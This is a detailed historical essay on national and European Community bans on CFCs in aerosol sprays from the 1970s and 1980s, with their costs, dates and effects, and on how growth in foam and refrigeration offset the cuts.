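By 1993 these changes could prevent little CFC use. A federal tax had made CFCs expensive since 1990, and governments had agreed to end most production by 1996. The EPA knew of no company that still used CFCs in string confetti. It included aerosols in general mainly because some companies might otherwise have gone back to CFCs. Many manufacturers had switched to HCFCs, related gases that contain hydrogen and do less harm to ozone, but Congress had banned those in most aerosols from January 1994.

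Medical sprays took longer to phase out. The FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential-Use Determinations* (2002) removed the word "propellant" from the agency's rule and extended the rule to any pressurized product that releases an ozone-depleting substance. It ended the exemption for nasal steroids, because patients already had pumps and other alternatives, and for contraceptive foams, which nobody sold with CFCs any more. A new exemption now required "compelling evidence" of an important public health benefit that patients could not otherwise get.

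The FDA also explained why it still needed rules about products even though the Montreal Protocol had nearly ended CFC production. The Protocol controls the manufacture and import of new CFCs, so only the Clean Air Act prevented a company from using an old stockpile to make party streamers.

### Why the switch was cheap

CFCs were good propellants because they are non-flammable, dissolve other ingredients well and give a fine spray. For most products, however, companies could use hydrocarbons or carbon dioxide instead, or replace pressurized cans with pumps, sticks, wipes, liquids or powders. Many had already done so. In March 1978 the EPA estimated that CFCs propelled 20 per cent of aerosol products, down from 50 per cent five years earlier, and said that the ban would cost much less than if it had come sooner.

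The best contemporary estimate of the cost is the EPA's for the 1977 proposal, as reported by the CPSC. The EPA expected the aerosol industry to lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, or $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion in all. Consumers would save $58 million to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less.

Americans bought 2.4 billion aerosol cans a year, and the ban would affect between a third and a half of them. A saving of 8 to 19 cents on each of those 0.8 to 1.2 billion cans comes to between $64 million and $228 million, close to the EPA's range. Some of the industry's loss was presumably the same money that consumers would save, so the cost to the country as a whole was smaller than the industry's figure. The calculation assumes that buyers would be equally happy with the cheaper product, but the FDA accepted that some people would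 miss their sprays and counted this as a cost.

The FDA expected about 1,700 people to lose their jobs, mostly in companies that filled cans or made valves and containers, though it also expected some offsetting new jobs elsewhere. Small filling companies had the hardest time because they needed capital to convert their equipment to flammable hydrocarbons, and the FDA conceded that some might close.

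Industry also warned of a shortage of pumps. American factories made about 300 million a year, far fewer than the number of cans the ban would affect, although they might be able to double output each year. The FDA agreed that demand could exceed supply for a while, but it pointed out that nobody had reported a shortage of alternatives in the shops, even though propellant sales had fallen sharply.

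The alternatives also had risks. To make hydrocarbons less flammable, some manufacturers mixed them with methylene chloride, a solvent that had caused mutations in laboratory tests. Dow Chemical and the National Cancer Institute were testing whether it caused cancer. The FDA said it would act on the results but would not delay the ban for them. It also would not wait for companies to finish safety tests on HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, which might have let them keep making aerosols without the fire hazard.

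A commenter asked whether a tax on CFC sprays could replace the ban. The commissioner doubted that a tax would cut sales enough, and Congress would have had to pass it. He also objected in principle, because a tax would let people willing to pay more for a spray decide how much risk everyone else had to bear.

The EPA credits the 1978 ban with cutting American use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 per cent, and so eliminating nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption. In 1977 the agencies had expected the ban to remove about 60 per cent of American emissions. That estimate is compatible with the EPA's consumption figure because sprays release their gas sooner than other products, and so accounted for a larger share of emissions than of consumption.

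The ban accounts for only part of the 95 per cent cut. If the EPA measured from the 1973 level, the cut left about 26 million pounds (12 kt) a year, and a little over two-fifths of the reduction had happened by 1977, some of it probably in anticipation of the ban. Most clearly, the rule removed most of what remained, including the sales of companies that had resisted consumer pressure, and kept competitors from going back to CFCs once the publicity faded.

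## The bans in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Canada

In January 1978, Sweden decided to ban CFC sprays, about two months before the American agencies published their final rules. Norway and Canada later adopted bans. Denmark cut its aerosol use sharply in the same years, but apparently without a ban.

Sweden, Norway and Denmark made no CFCs, and the four countries together probably used less than 5 per cent of world output. Giving up sprays would cost them little, but it would also do very little to protect the ozone layer.

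### Sweden's two dates

Popular accounts credit Sweden with the first national ban, in January 1978, but disagree about the day. EarthSky's *Sweden went 1st in banning aerosol sprays on January 23, 1978* gives 23 January, while JURIST's *Sweden becomes first nation to ban aerosols* gives 29 January. The earlier date is more plausible, because 29 January 1978 was a Sunday.

Either way, Sweden made the decision in January, but the ban took effect later. In October 1978 the EPA reported that Sweden would begin to end the use of CFCs in aerosols on 30 June 1979. A survey of governments in UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980) lists the ban as in force since 1 July 1979. The dates probably differ because 30 June was the last day the use was legal.

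By then the American ban had taken full effect, making it the first national ban in force, though Sweden can still claim to have made the first final decision to impose one.

The Swedish ban covered only aerosol sprays that used CFCs, although JURIST also describes it as a ban on aerosol sprays in general. The ban allowed what UNEP calls "exceptional cases". The survey doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether Sweden's exemptions were narrower or wider than the American ones.

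### Norway

Norway's ban is harder to date. Nangle lists Norway among the countries that banned CFC propellants, but gives no year and mentions no exemptions. The EPA's October 1978 summary of foreign measures does not mention Norway.

Norway's ban probably took effect after Sweden's, and perhaps not until the 1980s. The best evidence is a UNEP survey that covers replies up to 1 November 1979. In one table, Sweden's entry includes the date of its ban, while Norway's includes the amount of CFC its industries used in 1978 but no mention of a ban.

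### Denmark

There is little evidence that Denmark banned CFC sprays in the 1970s. As a member of the European Community, it was subject to a Community decision to cut aerosol use of CFCs by at least 30 per cent by the end of 1981. In July 1981 UNEP asked governments what they had done to reduce CFC use. In its reply, printed in UNEP's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982), Denmark said it had already met the Community's target. It didn't mention a national ban, which would have been an obvious thing to include.

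Danish companies put 1,824 tonnes of CFCs into aerosols in 1976, 1,282 tonnes in 1978 and 952 tonnes in 1979, a drop of 48 per cent in three years. By then, aerosols accounted for only 22 per cent of the country's CFC use, and foam for 49 per cent.

Nangle's 1989 list of bans also leaves Denmark out, although it includes Belgium, another Community member, but the list may be incomplete. In March 1994 Denmark notified GATT, the world trade body that preceded the World Trade Organization, of an order prohibiting medicinal aerosols that contained certain ozone-damaging substances (GATT, 1994). Governments usually dealt with medicines last, so Denmark had probably banned ordinary CFC sprays by then. But if it did so after its 1981 reply to UNEP, the ban came too late to count among the early ones.

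### Canada

In October 1978 the EPA reported that Canada had already reduced CFCs in sprays voluntarily and was developing regulations. By the time Canada answered UNEP's 1981 inquiry, it had regulations in place to protect the ozone layer. Elrifi (1990), in *Protection of the Ozone Layer*, dates the Canadian ban on non-essential aerosol uses to the late 1970s. If that is right, the rules date from the very end of 1978 or from 1979, though 1980 is also possible on the official evidence alone.

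Canada's ban was based on the Environmental Contaminants Act, in force since April 1976. Canada told UNEP that the Act was designed to protect health and the environment from contaminating substances. In its reply, Canada named only this Act, whereas the American rules rested on several. Canada also told UNEP that the federal government could not supply production figures because the Act protected manufacturers' commercial secrets.

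Industry data show that Canadian use of CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-22 together fell by 9 per cent, from 21,500 tonnes in 1974 to 19,500 tonnes in 1978, and that by 1980 sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had fallen to between 55 and 60 per cent of their 1974 peak. The first comparison includes CFC-22, a refrigerant whose use was growing, so it understates how far the two main propellants had already fallen by 1978. The voluntary phase may therefore have achieved more, relative to regulation, than these figures suggest.

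The first Canadian ban left some CFC sprays on the market. According to 1988 figures in McDonald's *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (1989), aerosols still accounted for 1,900 of the 20,800 tonnes of CFCs used in Canada, or 9 per cent. In 1989 the government proposed a wider ban, to start on 1 January 1990. The ban would exempt certain medical sprays, as well as industrial sprays that had no available alternative and for which flammability was a particular concern. The province of Ontario planned to eliminate all CFC aerosols except prescription drugs from 1 July 1989.

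Canada's notice to GATT (1990) describes the new federal rules, which prohibited the import, manufacture and sale of certain products made with or containing ozone-depleting substances. According to McDonald, the rules covered not only sprays but also food and drink containers made with CFCs and small portable fire extinguishers containing halons, related gases that also destroy ozone.

### How little the cuts could achieve

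World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1978 was about 709 kt, according to UNEP. The table compares each country's use with that total.

| Country | CFC use (tonnes) | Of which aerosols | Use as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1978 | about 2,100 | 900 | 0.3% |
| Denmark, 1977 | about 3,950 | 1,423 | 0.6% |
| Sweden | perhaps 6,000 | not reported | under 1% |
| Canada, 1978 | 19,500, including CFC-22 | not reported | under 3% |

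The Swedish figure is a rough guess. Sweden gave UNEP no quantities, so the figure assumes that Swedes used as much CFC per person as Danes did.

If Norway had stopped putting CFCs into sprays, it would have saved 900 tonnes a year, which the world's factories made in about 11 hours. This figure excludes CFCs in imported sprays, so a ban that covered imports would have saved somewhat more, but still very little compared with world output. Canada's cut was much larger, but its annual sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 still fell by less than 10,000 tonnes between 1974 and 1980, or little more than 1 per cent of world output in 1974.

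In the United States, annual CFC releases from sprays fell by nearly 100 kt between 1973 and 1977, before the federal ban took effect. That drop was more than three times the combined CFC use of Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Canada for all purposes.

### Why these governments moved

The replies to UNEP give quantities and dates but not motives, so any explanation has to rest largely on circumstances. One is that Sweden, Norway and Denmark had no CFC manufacturers to protect, whereas in the United States DuPont sent chemists to argue against bans before committees in Oregon and Nevada. The cost of a Nordic ban fell on foreign suppliers and on the companies that filled cans, which could switch to another gas.

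Those filling industries were also small. Swiss companies, which reported both cans and tonnages to UNEP, used 5,913 tonnes of CFCs to fill 52.6 million cans in 1977, or about 112 grams per can. At the same rate, Norway's 900 tonnes would have filled about 8 million cans a year and Denmark's 1,423 tonnes about 13 million. These estimates are rough because propellant mixes and can sizes varied, but both are far below the 2.4 billion cans Americans were buying each year. In a small country, CFC use could depend on a couple of factories. Ireland's use fell sharply in 1974 and 1975 because two large filling plants closed.

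But having no CFC producers cannot be the whole explanation. Finland had none either, and it used 930 tonnes of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, slightly more than Norway, but it reported no ban to UNEP and does not appear on Nangle's list. Canada regulated even though it had enough capacity in 1980 to make 32,000 tonnes of the three main CFCs a year, nearly two-thirds more than it had used in 1978.

The American ban helps explain Canada's position. Canadian companies competed with American ones that had already given up CFC propellants or would soon have to, so a similar rule in Canada put them at little disadvantage. Alternatives were also already in production in the United States. This explanation is an inference from the timing, but it fits the sequence of voluntary cuts followed by regulation.

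A ban also depended on legal powers. Canada had passed a suitable law before it needed one, but the Swiss government told UNEP that it had no sufficient legal basis for a ban. Switzerland otherwise seemed a good candidate for an early ban, because it had no CFC producers and nearly 90 per cent of the CFCs its industry processed went into aerosols. A bill on environmental protection had been before parliament since the autumn of 1979, and the government planned to ban CFC sprays, with exceptions, once it became law. Until then, the government could only press the industry to make voluntary cuts.

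Governments of northern countries may also have thought their people were at greater risk. By November 1979, the newer models that UNEP reviewed predicted that ozone loss would increase with latitude. The same review linked sunlight to skin cancer, particularly among light-skinned people, who made up most of the population in all four countries. The predictions about latitude may have come too late to influence Sweden's decision of January 1978, but Norway and Canada could have taken them into account.

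A small country's ban does almost nothing for its own ozone. Some governments used their small share of CFC use as a reason to do nothing. Several told UNEP that they did not use CFCs, so "their ozone layer" was safe and the problem belonged to the countries that made and used the chemicals. Sweden, by contrast, seems to have concluded that it needed other countries to act. Because it had already banned CFC sprays at home, it could ask others to do the same without embarrassment. In 1981 it offered to host the first meeting of experts on an ozone convention, which took place in Stockholm the following January.

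Canada was more hesitant at that point, although it later joined the Nordic countries in pressing for a treaty. It told UNEP that the only satisfactory way to speed up cooperation on limiting CFC production was to provide more and firmer scientific data. American manufacturers had made a similar argument against the bans of the 1970s. Evidently a government could accept a prediction as grounds for banning CFCs in hair spray at home and still think it too weak to support limits on production worldwide.

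### Weaker measures elsewhere

Other countries did less. The Netherlands required labels on aerosols containing CFCs. Swiss companies used 35 per cent less CFC to fill cans in 1980 than in 1977, under the voluntary arrangement. New Zealand, which also made no CFCs, told UNEP that its aerosol use had fallen by just under half between 1976 and 1979. Australia, which had its own producers, reported a fall of 31 per cent between 1974 and 1978, and Nangle puts its eventual reduction at 66 per cent.

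These figures, together with Denmark's 48 per cent, suggest that publicity, official pressure and cheap alternatives could cut CFC use in aerosols by a third to a half within a few years without a ban. In the United States, the ban and the decline before it cut this use by about 95 per cent.

Two countries tried to limit supply instead. According to Nangle, Portugal banned CFC production and set import quotas, while Brazil capped its production capacity. Brazil told UNEP that it was making 12,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 a year in plants able to make 17,000. If the cap was set at 17,000 tonnes, Brazilian output could still have grown by about 40 per cent.

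## The European Community's aerosol cut and capacity cap

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a cap like Brazil's on a much larger scale. It had nine members in 1980 and made over 40 per cent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12. It told its industry to use 30 per cent less of the two gases in spray cans and to build no new capacity for making them. Companies had already made most of the aerosol cut before it became law, and the capacity limit was so far above actual output that it didn't force anyone to produce less.

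### From the 1978 Resolution to the 1980 Decision

The idea of a capacity cap came before the aerosol cut. In August 1977, three months after the American agencies proposed their ban, the European Commission, the Community's executive, recommended that member states cooperate on research, press the aerosol and foam industries to look for alternatives, have leaks from equipment stopped, and allow no increase in production capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12. It noted that some members were considering their own rules, which might have obstructed trade in sprays within the common market.

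On 30 May 1978 the Council, the decision-making body of ministers from the member governments, adopted a resolution containing much the same list. The text, reprinted in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1979), contained no call to reduce the use of CFCs in sprays or anything else.

In December 1978 West Germany hosted a conference in Munich at which governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, unanimously recommended a significant cut in CFC releases over the next few years. Less than two weeks later the West German delegation asked the Council to consider cutting CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1975 level by January 1981, with further cuts if the scientific evidence became more worrying. The Commission kept the 30 per cent cut in its proposal but measured it from 1976 and moved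 the deadline to the end of 1981.

Ministers agreed on 17 December 1979. Four days later a British minister told Parliament that the Community had no other plans to reduce CFCs, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) put two obligations on member states:

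- industry in their territory must not increase its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12;
- by 31 December 1981, industry must use at least 30 per cent less of these gases to fill aerosol cans than in 1976.

The second obligation covered cans filled for export but not imported ones. Governments could choose their own methods, and most relied on voluntary agreements with industry.

The Commission had also wanted each government to supply figures by June 1982 so that it could check the cut country by country, but the Council left this requirement out. As a result, the Commission could report that the Community as a whole had beaten the target, but not whether each member had met its own obligation. As late as December 1987, British ministers said that no separate production figures were available for any member state (Hansard (1987)).

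The target was easy to meet because aerosol sales in 1979 were already 22.8 per cent below the 1976 level, so about three-quarters of the required cut came before the Decision. The European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980) attributed the fall to new propellants and changes in what people bought, but could not determine how much each contributed. Fillers were making fewer hair sprays and deodorants, which contained a lot of CFC, and more household products, which often contained none.

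### Defining capacity

The 1980 Decision didn't say what production capacity meant. The answer came two and a half years later, in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982):

capacity in tonnes a year = full output in 24 hours of continuous running × average number of days a year the plants can run

The number of operating days a year had to allow for normal maintenance and safe operation. The weighted average for the Community's ten producers was 332 days, and their total capacity was 480,000 tonnes a year, or about 1,450 tonnes per operating day.

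That total included every line that was making CFC-11 or CFC-12 on 26 March 1980, even if it made them for only part of the year. Because the formula measures what a line could make, these part-year lines apparently counted as if they could make the two chemicals all year. The definition was reasonable in engineering terms, but it made the limit generous.

The Council also rejected a tighter rule on sprays. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981) would have capped aerosol use at its 1981 level. This left the 1980 ceiling as the only legal limit, which works out at about 123,800 tonnes for the Community, compared with sales of 116,139 tonnes in 1981. In February 1985 the Commission nevertheless assured other governments that aerosol use would not go back above the 1981 level. Sales stayed below that level through 1984,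 although neither Decision required it.

For foam, refrigeration and solvents, the 1982 Decision called on member states only to cooperate in reducing losses. This led to codes of practice with no legal force.

### How much room the cap left

The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) give the producers' figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12. The last column compares output with the 480 kt limit.

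| Year | Output (kt) | Aerosol sales in the Community (kt) | Other sales in the Community (kt) | Exports (kt) | Output as share of 480 kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 326.4 | 176.9 | 67.1 | 83.6 | 68% |
| 1977 | 319.1 | 162.6 | 70.4 | 81.2 | 66% |
| 1978 | 307.0 | 150.4 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 64% |
| 1979 | 304.2 | 136.6 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 63% |
| 1980 | 295.7 | 126.4 | 90.4 | 79.4 | 62% |
| 1981 | 300.1 | 116.1 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 63% |
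| 1982 | 289.0 | 111.7 | 95.1 | 82.0 | 60% |
| 1983 | 310.2 | 113.9 | 102.5 | 91.2 | 65% |
| 1984 | 322.2 | 114.7 | 103.1 | 103.4 | 67% |

Aerosol sales fell by 35 per cent over the eight years, while output fell by 1 per cent. Output includes small amounts that the producers imported, and the figures from 1981 onwards include Greece, which joined the Community that year.

In 1983 the plants ran at about 65 per cent of capacity, so output could have risen by a factor of 1.55 before reaching the cap. In 1982, the year of the second Decision, the factor was 1.66. The cap was also well above the most the industry had ever produced. The Commission had estimated 1974 production for all of Western Europe, including countries outside the Community, at 360,000 tonnes.

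In its 1980 review, three months after the first Decision, the European Commission noted that capacity had exceeded demand for some years. Companies therefore had no reason to build the plants that the Council had forbidden.

The Commission estimated that the limit might start to constrain production by 2000. This is consistent with sales for uses other than aerosols, which grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1976 to 1983. If aerosol sales and exports stayed constant, those other sales would have to rise from about 103,000 to 272,000 tonnes to fill the spare capacity, which would take 16 years at that rate. Exports grew by 12,000 tonnes in 1984, and continued growth would bring the date forward.

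The cap also did not restrict imports or apply to plants that European companies owned elsewhere. It left out CFC-113 and CFC-114, whose combined output in the Community rose from 23,500 tonnes in 1976 to 53,600 in 1984. The preamble to a later Community regulation described the two Decisions as "of limited effect" and as covering only two substances.

The Community had several chances to lower the limit. The 1982 Decision called for a review by the end of June 1983 and for any further measures by the end of that year. But estimates of ozone loss were falling. In April 1983 UNEP's Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer estimated the eventual loss from CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 3 to 5 per cent, down from its 1980 estimate of about 10 per cent. The European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1983) concluded that no change of policy was needed and suggested another full review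 by the end of 1985. In November 1985 the Commission postponed that review to the second half of 1986.

### The case for a cap

The European Commission defended the cap most fully during the treaty talks, in *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985). A limit on capacity is easy to check, because a handful of companies make CFCs while many thousands use them. To enforce it, inspectors have to know whether anyone has added a production line, whereas to enforce an aerosol ban they have to know what is in each can.

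A capacity limit also covers every use at once. The Commission's main complaint about aerosol-only controls was that factories could sell the same CFCs to foam makers instead. Under a production cap, more CFCs for foam must eventually mean less for other uses. The Commission added that a cap would let recycling and substitutes develop wherever they cost least. This argument is sound for a cap that makes CFCs scarce, but a third of capacity was idle, so foam makers had no more reason to economize than before.

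The Commission answered that the world could safely tolerate the extra output. The companies that reported to the American Chemical Manufacturers Association made most of the world's CFCs, and they had produced about 645 kt in 1983. Multiplying this by the Community's own factor of 1.55 gives 1,000 kt, a level of world output that the Commission argued current science allowed. UNEP's committee had concluded in October 1984 that total ozone would change little over the next few decades unless CFC production kept growing to several times its current level. But 1,000 kt was nearly a quarter more than the same companies had made in 1974, their peak year. The Commission was using the latest, low estimate of ozone depletion to justify a permanent ceiling, only six years after the central estimate had been 16.5 per cent.

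The Community's decision to cap production capacity was sounder than the level it chose. McDonald explains that the Montreal Protocol also regulates production, consumption and trade because end-users are dispersed and hard to monitor. But the Protocol based its limits on what countries actually made and used in 1986, so producers had no comparable room to increase output by using idle plant.

### Did the cap protect exporters?

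A treaty modelled on the European Community's rules would have suited the Community's producers. They could have kept most of their aerosol business. They also had almost 158,000 tonnes of unused capacity in 1984, which they could have used to supply foreign customers. A country with no CFC plants would have had to keep buying from countries that had them, unless it qualified for the relaxation the Community offered to developing countries.

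UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, prepared for a 1986 workshop, reports that exports from the Community grew from 25.5 per cent of its producers' sales in 1976 to 32.2 per cent in 1984. The Community's share of world output rose from 41 per cent in 1976 to 43 per cent in 1978, while American producers were losing much of their home market.

Still, the timing counts against the idea that ministers designed the cap to win export markets. Exports were slightly lower in 1980 than in 1976, and lower again in 1982 than in 1981. The sustained rise came in 1983 and 1984, after both Decisions. Canadian companies also had proportionally more spare capacity than European ones. They could make 31,400 tonnes a year and made 16,400 in 1984.

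Protecting domestic industry is the more likely original motive, and the Commission more or less admitted it. In its 1980 review, the Commission warned that cutting aerosol use much beyond 30 per cent would probably cause social and economic problems for CFC producers and related industries, because the producers already had too much capacity and aerosols took 45 per cent of their output. It also worried about small companies that filled cans, particularly in Denmark and Ireland, where converting to flammable hydrocarbons might put some out of business. It mentioned Italy's mines for fluorspar, the mineral that supplies the fluorine in CFCs, as well.

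By the mid-1980s the cap protected an export business, whatever ministers had intended in 1980. A government that agreed to replace it with a tight limit on actual output would have given up sales.

### Britain, France and West Germany

The Community based both Decisions on Article 235 of its founding treaty, because the treaty then gave it no specific powers over the environment. Article 235 required a unanimous vote in the Council, so any member could block the deeper cut West Germany wanted.

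Britain was one of those. Officials there linked about 50,000 jobs directly or indirectly to making or using CFCs. Britain also filled more spray cans than any other member, 563 million in 1978, and its production was still growing.

Its objections were scientific as well as commercial. The European Commission's 1980 review found that similar British and American models gave similar results. Three British models put the eventual ozone loss at 11, 13 and 16 per cent, close to the American 16.5. The two sides disagreed about how much to trust the models. British scientists thought the atmosphere was too complicated for a model whose only dimension was height, and doubted that a single global average meant much.

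They also calculated that stopping all CFC emissions in January 1983 instead of January 1979 would raise the greatest ozone loss from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. The Commission took this to mean that a five-year delay was acceptable, though it admitted that five years would not be enough to settle the problems with the models. The calculation assumed that emissions would then stop completely, which neither Britain nor the Commission was proposing, so it did not show the effect of a delay followed by a 30 per cent cut in one use.

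ICI was the larger of Britain's two CFC producers. After the Protocol, ministers said that officials kept in close touch with both companies about substitutes and that ICI was rapidly increasing its investment in developing them, according to Hansard's *chlorofluorocarbon gases*. The government still preferred the Community's approach in June 1988, when a minister, Colin Moynihan, told Parliament that controlling supply was better than controlling specific uses such as aerosols (Hansard (1988)). A month later, Moynihan denied an opposition member's suggestion that Britain had argued within the Community for smaller cuts than the Community itself proposed (Hansard (1988)).

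France had similar interests. About 20,000 French jobs depended on making and using aerosols. By the mid-1980s, the state-controlled oil company Elf Aquitaine owned Atochem, the main French CFC producer, so a limit on CFCs would also have cost the government money as an owner.

An industry estimate of the propellants used in 1979 shows how much the members differed:

| Country | Share of aerosol cans using CFCs |
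|---|---|
| France | 70% |
| Britain | 68% |
| West Germany | 67% |
| Italy | 60% |
| Denmark | 55% |
| Belgium | 50% |
| Netherlands | 10% |

West Germany campaigned for a Community cut despite its position in this table. Its aerosol industry reduced its use of CFCs by 27 per cent, from 48,200 tonnes in 1976 to about 35,000 in 1979. The cut the German delegation requested in December 1978 was close to what German companies would soon achieve anyway, and a common rule would oblige their competitors to do the same.

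The Netherlands had gone much further without a ban. A Dutch study estimated in 1977 that banning the existing CFC propellants in about 18 months would eliminate 725 to 950 jobs. A ban with about four years' notice, and with new fluorocarbon propellants to replace the old ones, would eliminate 200 to 400. Dutch fillers instead switched mostly to hydrocarbons, which propelled 70 per cent of their cans by 1979.

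The Community's figures were minimums, so a member could pass stricter rules of its own. Denmark did so in 1984 with an order that, according to UNEP, prohibited fully halogenated CFCs in most sprays from 1 January 1987, with exceptions for industrial products, fire extinguishers, food and medicines.

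## How growth in other uses offset the aerosol cuts

The aerosol bans did not cover refrigerators, car air conditioners, foams or solvents, and the European cap was too loose to restrain these uses. By 1986 their growth had offset almost all of the worldwide reduction in CFC use in aerosols since 1976. American officials saw the problem early. In October 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze total US CFC output, but it never issued the rule.

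### The arithmetic of the offset

From 1976 to 1983, growth in other uses offset just over half of the fall in aerosol sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 20 producers in Western Europe, the Americas, Australia and Japan. The companies' annual sales for aerosols fell by 220 kt, from 432 to 212 kt, while their sales for all other uses rose by 115 kt, from 318 to 433 kt, or 4.5 per cent a year. The American Chemical Manufacturers Association collected the figures, and the European Commission used them in its paper of February 1985.

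To cancel the whole saving, other uses had to reach 318 + 220 = 538 kt. At 4.5 per cent a year from 1976, that takes:

ln(538 ÷ 318) ÷ ln(1.045) ≈ 12 years

The calculation puts the full offset in 1988, but in the recorded sales, growth in other uses had almost offset the fall in aerosols by 1986. The table adds the yearly figures from two tables published by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). The last column divides the growth in other uses since 1976 by the fall in aerosol sales over the same period.

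| Year | Aerosols (kt) | Other uses (kt) | Total (kt) | Share of aerosol saving offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 432 | 318 | 751 | – |
| 1977 | 351 | 352 | 703 | 42% |
| 1978 | 307 | 374 | 681 | 44% |
| 1979 | 255 | 392 | 647 | 42% |
| 1980 | 243 | 397 | 640 | 41% |
| 1981 | 222 | 417 | 638 | 47% |
| 1982 | 208 | 391 | 599 | 32% |
| 1983 | 212 | 435 | 647 | 53% |
| 1984 | 219 | 476 | 694 | 74% |
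| 1985 | 220 | 483 | 703 | 78% |
| 1986 | 224 | 524 | 749 | 99% |

The total kept falling until 1982, and Albritton recalls that for a while the problem seemed like it might resolve itself. Then aerosol sales stopped falling, while other uses grew by more than 7 per cent a year from their low in 1982, a recession year.

Starting from 1976 makes the offset look a little faster than it was, because spray sales had already dropped by then. Output peaked at 813 kt in 1974, according to AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a later compilation of industry data. It recovered to 92 per cent of that level in 1986 and 99 per cent in 1987. In its 1988 analysis of the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits, the EPA estimated that sprays accounted for 59 per cent of the 1974 output, or about 480 kt. Measured from 1974, other uses had replaced roughly three-quarters of the lost spray sales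 by 1986 and nearly all of them by 1987.

These figures omit some of the growth. The association had no reports from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, China, India or Argentina, and the European Commission assumed that the association's members had about 90 per cent of world capacity. The figures also exclude CFC-113, an electronics solvent whose output rose from 104 kt in 1980 to 197 kt in 1986. Including it brings the 1986 total for the three gases to 945 kt. The 1974 total could have matched that only if companies had made over 130 kt of CFC-113 that year. They made only 707 kt in all the years up to 1979, so the combined output of the three gases was almost certainly higher in 1986 than in 1974.

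Emissions recovered more slowly than sales because much of the new CFC went into products that release it slowly. The EPA estimates that rigid polyurethane foam loses 14 per cent of its CFC in the first year and about 32 per cent within six years. The rest escapes eventually, so these products only delayed the damage.

The aerosol cuts still made a large difference to the amount of CFC in the air. If spray sales had stayed at 432 kt and other uses had grown as they did, companies would have sold about 957 kt in 1986 instead of 749 kt. Over the ten years from 1977, the cuts reduced total sales by about 1,860 kt, or two and a half years of output at the 1976 rate. The bans account for only part of that reduction, because spray sales had begun to fall before the bans.

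The total also stayed down within the United States. The EPA puts American output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 376 kt in 1974 and American use at 212 kt in 1985. The two figures are roughly comparable because the country imported and exported little of either gas, and they imply a fall of more than 40 per cent. The growth that offset the aerosol cuts took place mostly in other countries. Americans still used slightly more of the two gases per person in 1985 (0.91 kg) than people in the European Community (0.81 kg).

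### Cars, foams and circuit boards

The same sales figures show which uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew.

| Use | 1976 (kt) | 1986 (kt) | Change (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 224 | +69 |
| Closed-cell foam | 59 | 168 | +109 |
| Open-cell foam | 53 | 86 | +32 |
| Everything else except aerosols | 52 | 47 | −5 |

Foams account for about two-thirds of the net growth. Closed-cell foam traps CFC gas in its bubbles, which makes it an excellent insulator for buildings and refrigerators. Open-cell foam is the soft kind used in mattresses, furniture and car seats. CFCs also went into polystyrene egg cartons, cups and fast-food wrappers.

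The increase for refrigeration may be overstated. Between 1976 and 1977, the refrigeration figure rose by 26 kt while "all other uses" fell by 20 kt, which looks as if someone moved a category from one column to the other.

Car air conditioning was a particularly American use of CFCs. In 1985 equipment that leaks quickly, mainly car air conditioners, took more than half of the CFC-12 that the EPA could trace to a use in the United States, compared with about 14 per cent outside the United States. The EPA assumed that such equipment loses a tenth of its gas each year and the rest after four years.

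Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and precision instruments. About 85 per cent of it escaped within a year, so this use released CFCs almost as fast as aerosol sprays did.

### Growth that the bans may have caused

A ban on one use can encourage others by making the chemical cheaper. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) found some evidence of this in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy. When American aerosol makers stopped buying CFCs, CFC manufacturers had excess capacity and could not raise their prices. Real prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to offer large customers substantial discounts. If prices would otherwise have risen, foam and refrigerator makers bought somewhat more CFCs than they would have without the ban.

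Any fall in CFC prices after the aerosol cuts probably did little to increase other uses. Those uses were already growing strongly in the 1960s and early 1970s, when spray makers were still buying more CFC every year. The gas was also a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, so a difference of a few cents a pound would hardly have changed how many people bought one.

The location of the growth is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the American ban drove it. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies made them near their customers, and a glut caused by the ban should have lowered prices most in the United States. EPA estimates of the share that went into sprays imply that other American uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by only about a fifth between 1974 and 1985, from about 166 to 200 kt. In the rest of the reporting companies' market, other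 uses rose by about two-thirds. This is a rough test, because Americans already had more air conditioners in 1974 and so had less room to add them.

Foam packaging is the likeliest exception, since a shop can easily switch from a foam tray to a cardboard one if foam gets dearer.

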